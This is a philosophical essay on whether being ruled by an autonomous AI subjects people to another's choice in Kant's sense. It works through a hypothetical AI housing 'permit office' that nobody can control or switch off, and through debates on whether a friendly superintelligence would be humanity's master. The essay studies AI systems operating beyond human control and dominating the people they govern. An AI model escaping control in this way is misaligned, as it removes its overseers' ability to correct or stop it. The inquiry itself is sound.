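# Whether being ruled by an autonomous AI counts as being subject to another's choice

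## Kant's idea of freedom and why nature cannot wrong anyone

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a German philosopher who based his political theory on a single right, the right to freedom, which he held that every human being has from birth. By freedom he meant independence from constraint by another's choice. He worked the theory out in the Doctrine of Right, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, which first appeared in February 1797 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*. Only a being with choice can constrain anyone by its choice, so on this theory nature can harm people but cannot wrong them. A storm that destroys a family's house, for example, does not reduce the family's freedom as Kant understands it.

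That result causes little trouble as long as everything that rules people is made up of people, but autonomous AI complicates it. Autonomous AI systems select their own actions over long tasks without step-by-step instruction. They need not be autonomous in Kant's moral sense, in which a will is subject only to laws it gives itself. If such a system decided where the people of a town may live, they would have to fit their lives around its decisions, as tenants do with a landlord or farmers do with the rain. Kant's theory treats landlords and rain entirely differently, and deciding which comparison is right requires some of his vocabulary.

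### The right to freedom

Kant states the innate right to freedom at 6:237 (volume and page in the Academy edition, the standard German text). In the translation quoted in Wright's *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"* (2022), freedom is "independence from being constrained by another's choice". The German word for choice here is *Willkür*. W. Hastie's older translation, *The Science of Right*, renders it as "will", which blurs a distinction that matters later. The right extends only as far as one person's freedom can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. Kant holds that it already contains two further points, that nobody may bind others to more than they could bind him to in return and that every human being has the standing to be his own master.

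Freedom of this kind is a relation between people, though many readers still mistake it for a quantity. Love (2025), in *The Right to Freedom*, contrasts it with negative liberty, the more familiar idea that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with what they choose to do. On that idea, a law against assault takes some freedom from the would-be attacker in order to protect the victim's. On Kant's, the law takes nothing that belonged to the attacker, because a right to direct one's own will never included a right to direct someone else's body. Having more options also doesn't make a person more independent. A slave might have more options in slavery than out of it and still be a slave. Love gives the case of a patient for whom only one treatment holds any promise, and accepting it is still an important free choice.

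Kant tests particular actions by the universal principle of right (6:230). An action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, or if its maxim (the rule on which the agent acts) allows that coexistence. He concludes that anyone who hinders a person in an action or condition that passes this test wrongs that person. He adds that people may use force to stop a wrong (6:231). Because a wrong hinders freedom, force that stops it removes an obstacle to freedom and is consistent with right. Right, in Kant's sense (*Recht*), is therefore the part of morality that people may enforce against one another, which excludes kindness and gratitude.

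Scholars disagree about what counts as "constraint" in the definition. A chapter in Brecher and Hirsch's *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory* (2025) defends a narrow reading, on which another's choice constrains people when it puts them under an obligation they would not otherwise have. For instance, when someone acquires a field, everybody else comes under a duty to keep off it. One argument for this reading is that Kant describes the claim "this object is mine" as a piece of lawgiving that obliges all others (6:253). The broad reading includes force and threats generally, which fits the attention the Doctrine of Right gives to coercion. Which reading is right affects what a machine would have to do to constrain anyone. Nature cannot constrain anyone on either reading, because a flood does not make laws, and although it forces people from their homes, that force does not come from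 anyone's choice.

### Choice, persons and things

At 6:230, Kant limits right to the outward, practical relation of one person to another, so far as their actions can influence each other, directly or indirectly. Right concerns whether one person's choice is compatible with the other's, not whether an action disappoints somebody's wishes or what the parties were after. Whether a merchant resells his stock at a profit, for example, has no bearing on whether his purchase was rightful. Similarly, a man who is wholly indifferent to his neighbour's freedom, or wishes to infringe it, does the neighbour no wrong until he acts. So if an AI system turned out to be capable of wronging people, its goodwill would not settle whether its rule was rightful.

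Kant distinguishes choice from wish in *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (6:213). A capacity to do or refrain as one pleases is choice when it is joined with an awareness that one's action can bring its object about. Without that awareness, there is only a wish. In an example Wright reports, anyone can wish to walk on the moon and be home in time for dinner, but nobody can choose it. Nor can a person choose to have milk in his morning coffee when there is none in the house and no way to get any. Right protects choice, so a person has no complaint of right merely because circumstances put what he wished for out of reach.

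The question also depends on Kant's distinction between persons and things (6:223). A person is a subject to whom actions can be imputed, and a thing is anything to which they cannot. To impute an action to someone is to judge that they are its author and answerable for it, and in some cases for its results. Kant ties this distinction to freedom. He defines moral personality as the freedom of a rational being under moral laws, and he classes an object of choice that itself lacks freedom as a thing.

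These definitions imply that nature cannot wrong anyone. A wrong is an act contrary to duty. For Kant, something counts as an act only if it falls under laws of obligation, and we can apply those laws to it only by regarding its doer as free in choosing. A landslide has no such doer, so it is not an act, cannot breach a duty, and wrongs no one, however much it destroys. Saying that the hillside "took" the road only describes where the earth ended up.

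Kant's definitions leave a gap. The innate right concerns "another's choice", and choice as defined at 6:213 seems to require less than personhood as defined at 6:223. Choice is a capacity to do or refrain as one pleases, joined to an awareness of what one's action can achieve, and the definition does not yet mention moral law. Kant had little reason to worry about this, because human beings have both choice and personality. Animals, on his account, have at most a "brute choice" determined by sensuous impulse, whereas impulses affect human choice without determining it. Animals therefore lack the freedom that would make them more than things. A system that plans, predicts the effects of its actions and acts on those predictions, but to which nobody can sensibly impute a duty, is harder to classify.

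### Interference with a person and change in the world

People constantly affect one another through their choices, so independence cannot mean being unaffected by others. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whose *Force and Freedom* (2009) has shaped most recent discussion of Kant's political thought, therefore separates a person's purposes from what he calls purposiveness. In the passage Wright quotes, purposiveness is the "capacity to choose the ends you will use your means to pursue". A person's means are her body, her abilities and what she owns.

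Ripstein gives the example of a customer who goes to a shop for milk and finds that someone else has just bought the last quart. Another person's choice has defeated her plan, but she still has her money and can still decide what to do with it. The other shopper did nothing except "change the world in which you act", in Ripstein's words, and so did not wrong her. He says the same of somebody who stands where another person had hoped to stand, and of an owner who takes down his own fence and so exposes the land next door to the wind. Valentini's *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* relates Ripstein's example of Sam, who opens a shop beside John's, sells similar goods more cheaply and leaves John much worse off. Even so, John suffers no injustice on Ripstein's account, because he remains his own master throughout.

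According to Ripstein, interference with purposiveness takes two forms. One person may injure or restrain another's powers, as when he handcuffs a pianist, or he may usurp them by using them for purposes their owner did not set. Usurpation is more basic because it can happen without damage. Ripstein imagines a dentist who secretly fluoridates the teeth of a patient who campaigns against fluoride. The teeth are no worse, and possibly better, but the dentist has made a decision that belonged to the patient. Slavery is a larger-scale case of the same wrong. A slave with a generous master may have a comfortable life and many opportunities, but he is still unfree because every decision he makes is subject to the master's permission.

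Critics, including Wright and Valentini, object that nobody can apply this distinction without already knowing what belongs to whom. Here the distinction mainly helps to separate suffering a loss through another's choice from being under a master, which ordinary talk about "control" confuses. A person can lose a great deal through another's choice and remain independent, as John does, and someone under a master may lose nothing.

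### The landslide and the neighbour

A woman drives to work on a public road. One night a landslide buries it, and her detour adds forty minutes to the journey. If a neighbour who dislikes the traffic had instead blocked the road with two lorries, the detour would have been just as long. If freedom were simply a matter of how many routes were open to her, both obstructions would reduce it equally. Love describes a "bare" version of negative liberty that gives no special place to interference by other people, and on that version it is hard to see how the two cases could affect her freedom differently.

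On Kant's view, a neighbour who blocks a public road with his lorries wrongs a woman trying to drive along it, but a landslide that blocks the road does not. Her driving there is compatible with everyone else's freedom, and the neighbour hinders it through an act that she can impute to him. She can demand that he move the lorries, and a court can have them towed away over his protests, since force against a hindrance to freedom is consistent with right. If a landslide blocks the road, she can only dig. She owes the hillside no justification for digging, and no court could rule against the hillside.

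Contemporary republicans, who define freedom as not living under someone else's uncontrolled power to interfere, distinguish agents from nature, like Kant. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering with a person's choice as removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do one of these, and holds that only another agent, individual or collective, can interfere. A landslide can remove options, but it does not interfere because it is not an agent. Because Pettit includes collective agents, "another" need not be an individual human being and can be a council or company.

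An obstacle can wrong someone only if there is a will behind it, but not every such obstacle is a wrong. If the neighbour had fenced off his own field, which the woman had been using as a short cut, he would have changed the world in which she acts, like the shopper with the milk, without wronging her. If he had dug away the foot of the slope so that the hillside came down and blocked the road, he would have wronged her, even though the obstacle was earth. Kant's definition of right covers this case because it applies to actions that influence others "immediately or mediately" (in Hastie's translation), which includes acting on a person through a thing.

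Kant was struck by this contrast long before he had the theory. In the 1760s he wrote a set of remarks in connection with his *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* (1764). Kant's *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime and Other Writings*, a modern Cambridge edition, prints them with that book. In the remarks he grants that people depend on nature in many ways, but says that subjection to another human being's will is much harder to bear than this yoke of necessity. This is limited evidence, because it comes from private notes written some thirty years before the Doctrine of Right. It also concerns what is hard to bear, which depends partly on what people believe about their situation. Someone who mistook the lorries for a natural accident might feel no resentment, but the neighbour would still have wronged her. Even so, the remark shows that Kant started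 from the distinction between nature and other wills rather than deriving it from his legal definitions.

### The permit office

The question about AI needs a ruler that is neither a natural thing like a hillside nor, at least on the face of it, a person like a neighbour. In a hypothetical town with fewer homes than households, an AI system called the permit office decides who lives where. It ranks applications, weighs households' needs against each other, issues permits and revises its methods without waiting for instructions. The permits operate the locks, so no bailiff has to enforce them. Residents also learn from the permits whose home is whose, and treat that as binding. The office could therefore count as constraining residents on both the narrow and the broad reading of Kant's definition. A nurse applies for a flat near the hospital where she works, but the system refuses her and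 assigns her one across town.

In the first version, the controlled office, town officials run the system. They set its criteria, can overturn the nurse's refusal, and can switch the system off. A controller is any person or organisation that can direct, change or stop an AI system, so the officials are its controllers.

The released office uses the same software and reaches the same decision about the nurse, but its officials have moved the system onto machines that no one can reach, and no one can now control it. The officials are still alive, and the nurse can ask them why they did this, but they cannot get her the flat any more than she can.

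The orphaned office is the released office many years later. Everyone who commissioned, built or released the system has died, and nobody has gained control of it since. The system still allots the town's housing. A nurse from this later generation applies for the flat near the hospital and gets the same refusal, for the same reasons, from a system whose makers she could never have met.

The refusal leaves the nurse with the same long journey to work in all three versions, just as the woman on the road was equally late on both mornings. Whether anyone has wronged the nurse depends on what the permit office is, and each obvious answer has a problem. If the system is a thing, its decisions are like weather, and she can only complain of bad luck and look for a way around it. But the system, unlike weather, reads applications and ranks one household above another. If the system is a chooser,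 then another's choice settles where she may live, and she has a master, even if it gives her the flat she wants. That would put software on the same side of Kant's division as the slaveholder, though it is far from clear that anyone could impute a duty to it. If the system is a tool, like the neighbour's lorries, then someone else rules her by means of it. In the controlled office, she can name the officials who do. In the released office, the people she would name have lost control of the tool, and in the orphaned office they are dead.

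## The view that an AI has no will and so subjects no one

If the AI that runs the permit office is only a thing, its refusal of the nurse's application is bad luck, though calling it that can sound evasive when the refusal determines where she lives and how far she travels to work. In most towns the alternative is a housing officer, who has a will of his own. If he may decide as he likes, she depends on his choice even when he decides in her favour. On this view she is in a better position with the machine, because it has no will for her to depend on.

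The fullest argument of this kind comes from republican political theory rather than from Kant's followers. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) define rule by automation as any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law. Their examples include cameras that fine drivers for running red lights and algorithms that decide on bail and parole. They accept that these systems may be biased or opaque, but argue that the systems still make people freer. They mean freedom in the republican sense of not being dominated, where to be dominated is to live under another's uncontrolled power.

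### Taking the decision away from the official

Sparks and Jayaram take their account of domination from Pettit's earlier work. On this account the dominator must be an agent, must be able to interfere intentionally with someone's choices, and must hold that power arbitrarily, which means at least that nobody controls it. Because the interference must be intentional, nature and chance cannot dominate anyone. Domination does not require actual interference, so a master who leaves his slave alone still dominates him.

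Republicans usually look to the rule of law for a remedy, because an official who must follow a statute acts as a public servant and not on his own will. But somebody has to decide which statute covers a case and what it requires, and the official can still act on his own will wherever the wording leaves room. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a rule that lets police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if all citizens have equal influence over the rule, it rests on reasons they can all accept, and they can contest any search, the wording is so vague that the authorities will often defer to the officer's judgement. Whether he searches someone in the street is therefore largely up to him.

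Pettit has argued that discretion under such conditions does not dominate anyone, provided that officials face punishment for abuse and people have good reason to trust them. Sparks and Jayaram disagree. They add that even if he is right in theory, governments find that kind of trust very hard to secure. Pettit might reply that somebody has to administer the law, because without it citizens would dominate one another, so that freedom must be compatible with some official discretion. Their answer is that machines make much of this discretion avoidable. A loan system can compare an applicant with a standard of creditworthiness and return a decision without any human judgement in the particular case, and a court system might work similarly. Their central argument has four steps:

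1. Only an agent who can interfere intentionally and arbitrarily can dominate anyone.
2. Automated systems are not agents, because they have neither wills nor intentions.
3. An official with discretion is such an agent.
4. Replacing the official's discretion with an automated system therefore removes a source of domination without adding a new one.

Defenders of this view claim two further benefits. An automated system applies its rules consistently, so people can foresee its decisions and plan around them. It also gives them no reason to flatter anyone. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. A nurse who depends on a housing officer has a reason to laugh at his jokes and to keep quiet about the damp in her flat. She has no such reason with an automated permit office, because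 it has no moods and cannot be offended.

An autonomous system keeps only some of these advantages. Sparks and Jayaram have in mind machines that follow rules without discretion, whereas the permit office weighs one household's needs against another's and revises its own methods. The nurse may find its decisions as hard to predict as the housing officer's. She might also learn that it favours applications written in a certain style, and spend her evenings imitating that style. For a system like this, the case depends almost entirely on the second step, the claim that it has no will.

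The argument also concludes only that automation reduces domination, not that people under a machine are subject to no one. Sparks and Jayaram endorse automation only where the people's representatives (or their delegates) put it in place, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. These conditions answer the objection that machines transmit their deployers' power. In the orphaned office, the deployers are dead, so the argument can take its strongest form, which is that neither the system nor any living person behind it has a will to which the nurse is subject.

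### Lotteries and laws made by the dead

Sparks and Jayaram find further support in social egalitarianism, the view that equality is the absence of social hierarchy. They draw on the legal scholar Paul Gowder, who holds that the rule of law prevents hierarchy partly by requiring officials to interpret rules reasonably and in good faith. An official who twists a rule for his own ends claims a power over citizens that they do not have over him. A badly designed machine may interpret a rule unreasonably, but Sparks and Jayaram say it cannot do so in bad faith, because it has no ends of its own.

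They also use the philosopher Niko Kolodny's distinction between two ways of giving people equal influence over a decision. A positive procedure, such as a vote, gives everyone some input. A "merely equal" procedure requires only that nobody have more influence than anyone else, so a lottery qualifies because nobody has any influence over the result. A vote may be the best way to choose an executive, and a lottery the right way to run a military draft. The lottery has the advantage that no faction can capture it. A conscript chosen by lottery may lose years of his life, but nobody used superior influence to select him.

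Kolodny sees a similar merit in old laws. Living people have no continuing social relations with the dead, so they can obey a statute from a past century without having the people who wrote it as their superiors. But living officials must enforce and adjudicate these laws, which restores the hierarchy. Sparks and Jayaram propose to automate enforcement and adjudication. They cite a later paper by Kolodny to support the claim that automated systems cannot be anyone's social superiors either.

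The orphaned office comes close to their ideal, since dead people chose its original criteria and no official applies them. The nurse cannot name any living person who decided her case and so stands above her. But the comparison with lotteries and old laws is imperfect, because the permit office ranks people, while a lottery ignores everything about them. If the office began sending every household with a foreign surname to the far side of town, some residents would be worse off than others for no acceptable reason. That would violate Gowder's further requirement that the law draw no irrelevant distinctions, and it could create a hierarchy among the residents even though nobody had acted in bad faith.

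Old laws also differ from the office in that a living legislature can repeal them, so leaving them in force is partly its own decision. Nobody can repeal the orphaned office's criteria, which may no longer be the ones its makers chose. The residents therefore have less control over their circumstances than people under inherited law. This weakens the suggestion that being ruled by the office is no worse than being ruled by an old statute, though it does not give the office a will. Kolodny's argument is also about inferiority, and a person with no superior might still be unfree if something other than a superior can dominate her.

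### Whether the ruler must be a natural person

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that political philosophers should worry about subordination, meaning a person's position beneath another in a social hierarchy, rather than about domination. Pettit disagrees in a 2026 paper responding to the book. Both are concerned with natural persons as victims. Pettit accepts that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals in it.

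Only Kolodny also requires the superior to be a natural person. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, reports that the relations Kolodny has in mind involve either interaction or membership of a common society, rank one party above the other, and hold among natural persons, not artificial or collective ones. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, repeats that only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to each other. He thinks it makes little sense to rank a person below a corporate body. Citizens can still be inferior to the officials who make the state's decisions because, as he puts it, behind the robes and badges the state is other people. There are also living people behind the controlled permit office, but not behind the orphaned one.

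Kolodny describes one kind of freedom as having no master, which he defines as the absence of certain relationships between persons. A solitary hermit has this freedom. If a master has to be a person, the nurse also has it with respect to the orphaned office. Kolodny also values freedom as having the resources to live a fulfilling life, which a hermit lacks because it requires other people's contributions. A nurse who spends four hours a day on buses may lack some of that freedom without having a master.

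Pettit holds that collective agents can dominate people as well as interfere with them. A local council dominates the residents of a district if it can discriminate against them as it likes, and a team of lifeguards would dominate bathers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Kolodny accepts that republican domination is this broad and that even an artificial person's will can dominate. He considers the breadth a defect, because any collection of people might unite against someone, which would make domination inescapable. Pettit replies that people who might form a group do not yet dominate anyone. He says domination requires an actual agent that has the power to interfere and knows it has the material means to do so, since an agent unaware of its means could not really use them.

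So neither philosopher's account of domination requires the ruler to be human. Kolodny's restriction applies to rank, so it can show that the nurse has no superior in the orphaned office, but not that nothing dominates her. To show that nothing dominates her, we would need a reason to deny that the office is an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans of Pettit's school hold that an agent needs a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Storms and diseases plainly lack this ability.

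Software is a harder case for the no-will view. The same entry describes warehouses in which algorithms assign workloads and can cut workers' hours or dismiss them, and the workers usually cannot contest the decision. It suggests that this may be mastery without any agent as master. A defender of the view must say either that the employer dominates the workers through the algorithm or that nobody does.

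In his 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal across some range of circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Sparks and Jayaram write that a dominator must be an agent "rather than a system", but on Pettit's definition some systems are agents. A camera that photographs every car crossing a line on red is at most a marginal case of an agent. The permit office looks much more like one, since it registers vacancies, compares households and adjusts its allocations to keep the town housed.

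Pettit does not discuss machines in the paper, and his examples are individuals and groups of people. One could also deny that software knows what power it has, which is a further condition he sets for being a dominator. Even so, Sparks and Jayaram cannot rely on his authority alone to claim that no automated system is an agent. They would have to argue that what goes on inside the permit office is not really representation, or that a system can pursue goals in this way without having a will.

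### The argument in Kant's terms

Kant did not consider such systems, Sparks and Jayaram do not argue from his premises, and Pettit expressly leaves Kantian claims aside. What follows is therefore a reconstruction of how a Kantian could hold the view:

1. The innate right to freedom protects people only against constraint by another's choice.
2. An AI system has no choice in Kant's sense.
3. An AI system's decisions therefore do not constrain anyone by its choice.
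4. Rule by an AI system therefore does not, in itself, violate anyone's innate right to freedom.

The words "in itself" matter because people who use or release a system have choice and may wrong others through it. The argument exempts only the machine, but it does so however powerful the machine is. On the Kantian version, people's inability to control a system matters only if the system has choice, although a system that nobody can switch off might seem to be a perfect example of the uncontrolled power republicans object to. Similarly, nobody can control a volcano, but the volcano is not the master of a town that depends on its staying quiet.

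When the orphaned office refuses the nurse the flat she wants, then, she suffers a misfortune and not a wrong. The misfortune could still ruin her, but she has no claim of right against the office, and she owes it no gratitude if it gives her the flat. A slave with a generous master, by contrast, has reason to be grateful for each permission because the master could have withheld it. The family that receives the flat near the hospital has not wronged her merely by accepting it, any more than a shopper who buys the last of the milk wrongs the next customer. She also owes the office no obedience. If the flat is empty and nobody else has a right to it, she may force the lock, just as she may dig through a landslide.

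If the system cannot choose, she is free to do this, but the system cannot make law either, and a permit is only a signal that opens a door. A man living in the flat near the hospital could not tell her to keep out merely because the system had let him in. He would need some other ground, such as a statute that the town passed while people still ran the office, or an agreement among the present residents. Sparks and Jayaram avoid the problem because they assume that people have made the law and use machines only to apply it. The orphaned office has been revising its methods for years, and it is doubtful how much of its current practice any human lawmaker authorised. The argument can therefore imply that the residents have no master while leaving it unclear what right any of them has to a home. That does not refute it, since people living under a volcano, which has no will either, also have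 to settle among themselves who owns which field.

### Rulers whom nobody can blame

Sparks and Jayaram think that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They look for an explanation in the exchange of roles between rulers and ruled. In the classical republican ideal, those who make decisions are later subject to them, which gives them a reason to be moderate. A machine never serves a sentence, but human judges seldom do either, so the lack of role exchange explains only part of the unease.

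The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson propose that it is enough if the judge and the defendant could have been in each other's places. Sparks and Jayaram reply with an imaginary society that selects a few children at random and makes them rulers for life. Any subject might have been a ruler, yet nobody would regard the rulers' decisions as democratic. They suggest that a machine's decisions lack something else, the chance for people to judge the decision-maker in return. People can blame a human official for a callous decision and resent it, and he can feel their resentment. People can criticise a machine or complain about it, but blame and resentment respond to the quality of someone's will, and Sparks and Jayaram assume that the machine has none.

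They do not settle whether people who lose the ability to blame their rulers also lose freedom. They mostly describe it as a loss to democratic community and to equality. At one point they suggest that officials and citizens might achieve non-domination by making their vulnerability mutual, which would connect the ability to blame one's rulers with freedom itself. They are unsure how much this ability matters, and allow that criticism and complaint may be enough.

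The loss of anyone to blame is better understood as a loss of something other than freedom. A slave may justifiably resent his master, and even shame him, and still be just as much a slave. Sparks and Jayaram themselves observe that husbands and wives have long been exposed to each other's blame in extremely unequal marriages. Conversely, a hermit has nobody to blame and no master. For Kant, people can blame someone for an act only if they can impute it to him. If the permit office has no choice, the nurse has nobody to blame because nobody has wronged her, and this lack cannot be a further wrong.

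She does lose a relationship with someone who must answer to her, which can be a serious loss. Blame can also protect freedom, because an official who expects resentment may hesitate to abuse his power, but this protection is needed only where there is a will to restrain. She can still complain. Pettit argues that people can have a complaint of injustice even when there is no offender to blame, because they can address it to a bystander who is able to put things right. His example is workers whose skills a new technology has made worthless, who can complain to a state that fails to help them. The nurse could similarly complain to a living town council that was able to build homes outside the permit office's control and did not.

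Sparks and Jayaram concede in a footnote that their claim about blame would be false of a highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", a case they call remote from their present concerns. The concession also affects their claim about domination, because their main reason for thinking that automated systems cannot dominate anyone was that such systems have no wills. An AI with something equivalent to a will might be a proper target for resentment, but it could also be a master. Anyone who restores the missing relationship by building a more human machine can therefore no longer rely on their argument that the machine subjects no one.

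The footnote does not cover the possibility that a system might be an agent by Pettit's definition, because it pursues goals well enough, and register its own power over people, even though it makes no sense to resent it. Such a system could dominate the residents of a town without being answerable to them for anything it did. The permit office may be a system of this kind.

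## The view that a powerful AI would itself be our master

Many people who worry about very powerful AI hope that its makers can at least make it kind. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". More recently, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they will protect people. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he told a conference in Las Vegas (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*).

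In *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI would make people its slaves even if it treated them well. He concludes that anyone who cares about human freedom has a strong reason to halt research that might produce such an AI.

### The pets of a kind owner

Sparrow shares Sparks and Jayaram's republican idea of freedom but reaches the opposite conclusion about machines. In the version he takes from Pettit, power over people is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track their interests as they themselves judge them. A dog with the run of the house may never feel its lead, but it has that freedom of movement only because its owner allows it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, describes a similar example from Pettit, of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it pleases. The horse is still not free, because the rider can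 pull on the reins at any time.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, and that power exercised in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. A defender of friendly AI might suggest that it ask people what they want and carry it out, like an executive that leaves legislation to others. Sparrow accepts that people can use AI this way, as a tool, but says that a government must be "hostage to reason" if its citizens are to be free. It must listen to them, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one, so it would listen to people only if it chose to.

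Hinton's proposal has the same difficulty. He says a mother and her baby are the only case we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But a baby's crying works only because the mother cares about the baby, and if she stopped caring, the baby could do nothing. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because, as Boran (2026) quotes him, "you can't fire your mother", but Sparrow objects to the arrangement precisely because people couldn't dismiss the AI.

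Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to turn against people stretches republican intuitions to their limits. If the guarantee is only that the AI will never want to harm anyone, he thinks people are still at its mercy, since it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Trying would also be risky, because the designers might fix its motives around a mistaken idea of people's interests.

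### What Sparrow assumes about the machine

Republicans hold that only an agent can dominate anyone, so Sparrow's argument needs the AI to be an agent. He mostly assumes this. For the sake of discussion, he supposes that "Strong" AI may arrive fairly soon and then improve itself into a superintelligence. He does not define "Strong" AI, but philosophers commonly use the phrase for a machine that really has a mind. He takes his definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system could perform that well without wanting anything. Sparrow still writes about the AI's whims and desires, and he compares it with dictators and pet owners, who do have wills.

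Sparrow comes closest to defending the assumption that a superintelligence would be an agent when he says it is unclear whether a system with built-in limits on its desires could be an agent and, "therefore", genuinely intelligent. He evidently thinks that genuine intelligence requires agency. If so, every genuine superintelligence is an agent, but we cannot tell that a machine is a genuine superintelligence just because it outperforms people. The permit office, for example, might predict where each household will be happy better than any housing officer could, yet not be intelligent in Sparrow's sense. His remark also gives republicans a reply, because a machine whose design took away its agency could not dominate anyone.

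Luck's paper gives a reason to doubt that way out. He points out that most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts that they are agents. God, on the usual conception, cannot have immoral desires and is still an agent. An AI that could not want to be unfriendly might therefore be an agent too. Although Luck is replying to Sparrow, this point extends Sparrow's worry, since a machine with thoroughly safe desires might still be a master. It doesn't show that any machine is an agent, because Luck starts with people and God, whom his readers already regard as agents, and asks whether limits on their desires would change that.

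Sparrow could fill the gap with Pettit's more recent account of agency. A superintelligence that ran a town would very probably be an agent on that account, and if it also registered its own power over the residents, it would meet the requirements of the republican argument. A Kantian version of the argument would also require the system to have choice.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he doubts that this would be so bad. He applies Sparrow's reasoning to God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. God need not intervene in the world, as long as God could. Sparrow's reasons then apply with little change. God's goodness does not give people control over God, they cannot overthrow God if they disagree, and they cannot look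 God in the eye as an equal. So if we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, we should not want God to exist either. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like there to be a God, even if they believe there isn't one.

Luck's solution is to reject the premise that people should want unlimited freedom. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI helps people transform themselves, and they become decadent and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one version, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In another, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though people have a master in it. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while leaving room for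 someone to interfere when it is right to do so.

Luck holds that only some bad behavior justifies interference. He says it would be wrong to override a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible, because children raised without any domination would lack adequate care and intimacy. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would use its power well. He claims only that, if it did, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad.

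Sparrow and Luck agree about freedom itself. They are also closer than they first appear on what we should want, since Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances have reason to agree to become an AI's pets. He insists only that they recognise this as a threat and not a promise. In Luck's example of what might justify the sacrifice, the AI prevents humans from killing and enslaving aliens, rather than making the humans better off, and Kant holds that force against a wrong is consistent with right. The example also raises a difficulty for republicans, because only a machine beyond the humans' control could protect the aliens. If the humans could switch it off, they would do so before attacking.

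But the story supports only a power to prevent atrocities, while Luck's optimal freedom permits interference whenever it is right, for any reason. In a footnote he accepts whatever degree of paternalism turns out to be warranted. That makes his argument about welfare rather than freedom, because it weighs people's freedom against their own good. The phrase "optimal freedom" obscures this shift. It sounds like a kind of freedom but describes how much latitude a good master would allow, and Pettit's horse may have an optimal amount of that too. Luck may be right that people should sometimes accept such an arrangement, but he has not shown that they would keep their freedom under it.

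### Kant on paternal government

In *Theory and Practice* (1793, 8:290–291), Kant imagines a government founded on benevolence towards the people, like a father's towards his children. The subjects would have to rely on the head of state's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", because it suspends the subjects' entire freedom and leaves them without any rights. They might not suffer at all, but the ruler treats them as unable to tell what is good for them, and so leaves them nothing to decide.

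Kant objects to governing by happiness partly because people disagree about what happiness is and keep changing their minds, so no general law could make them all happy. A superintelligent AI might avoid this problem by learning what suits each person and treating everyone differently. But Kant also holds that right derives entirely from people's freedom in their outward relations and has nothing to do with happiness. Knowing exactly what would please someone therefore gives nobody the authority to arrange her life. This second objection applies to any ruler with choice, however much that ruler knows.

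The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains that adults decide for children because children are immature, and that they do so while trying to bring them to maturity. In Hinton's proposal, by contrast, people would apparently remain babies permanently. Luck expressly declines to argue that adults are immature in the way children are. Without that claim, parents' authority over children does not support an AI's authority over adults.

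Some people might be content with that. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, as saying "we want to be the family pet". Sparrow thinks agreeing to this could conceivably be sensible, but Kant holds that such an agreement could not bind anyone. He says no legal transaction can make a person stop being his own master and become like a domestic animal, even if the new owner promises not to maim or kill him. Someone who contracted to have no rights would lose the right to make contracts, so the contract would cancel itself.

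Kant is more permissive than Sparrow about power that nobody can check. Sparrow wants citizens to be able to overthrow their government, whereas Kant says the head of state may coerce everyone else without being subject to coercion himself. Kant would therefore not call an AI a despot merely because nobody could remove it. He would ask whether it ruled through laws the whole people could have agreed to, or simply by its own will. He says one person's will cannot decide anything for another without injustice, and he makes no exception for a well-meaning will.

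Kant makes no exception for a superior being either. In a note to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:350), he imagines the most exalted being in the world apart from God, "a great Aeon". If he and the Aeon each do their duty in their own positions, he sees no reason why he should only have to obey while the Aeon has the right to command. God is exempt from this principle of equality because God is the only being to whom the concept of duty does not apply. A superintelligent AI with choice would be in the Aeon's position, so a Kantian could object to its rule without having to wish that God did not exist. Sparrow cannot simply use this reply to Luck, because Sparrow's argument concerns power and not the right to command.

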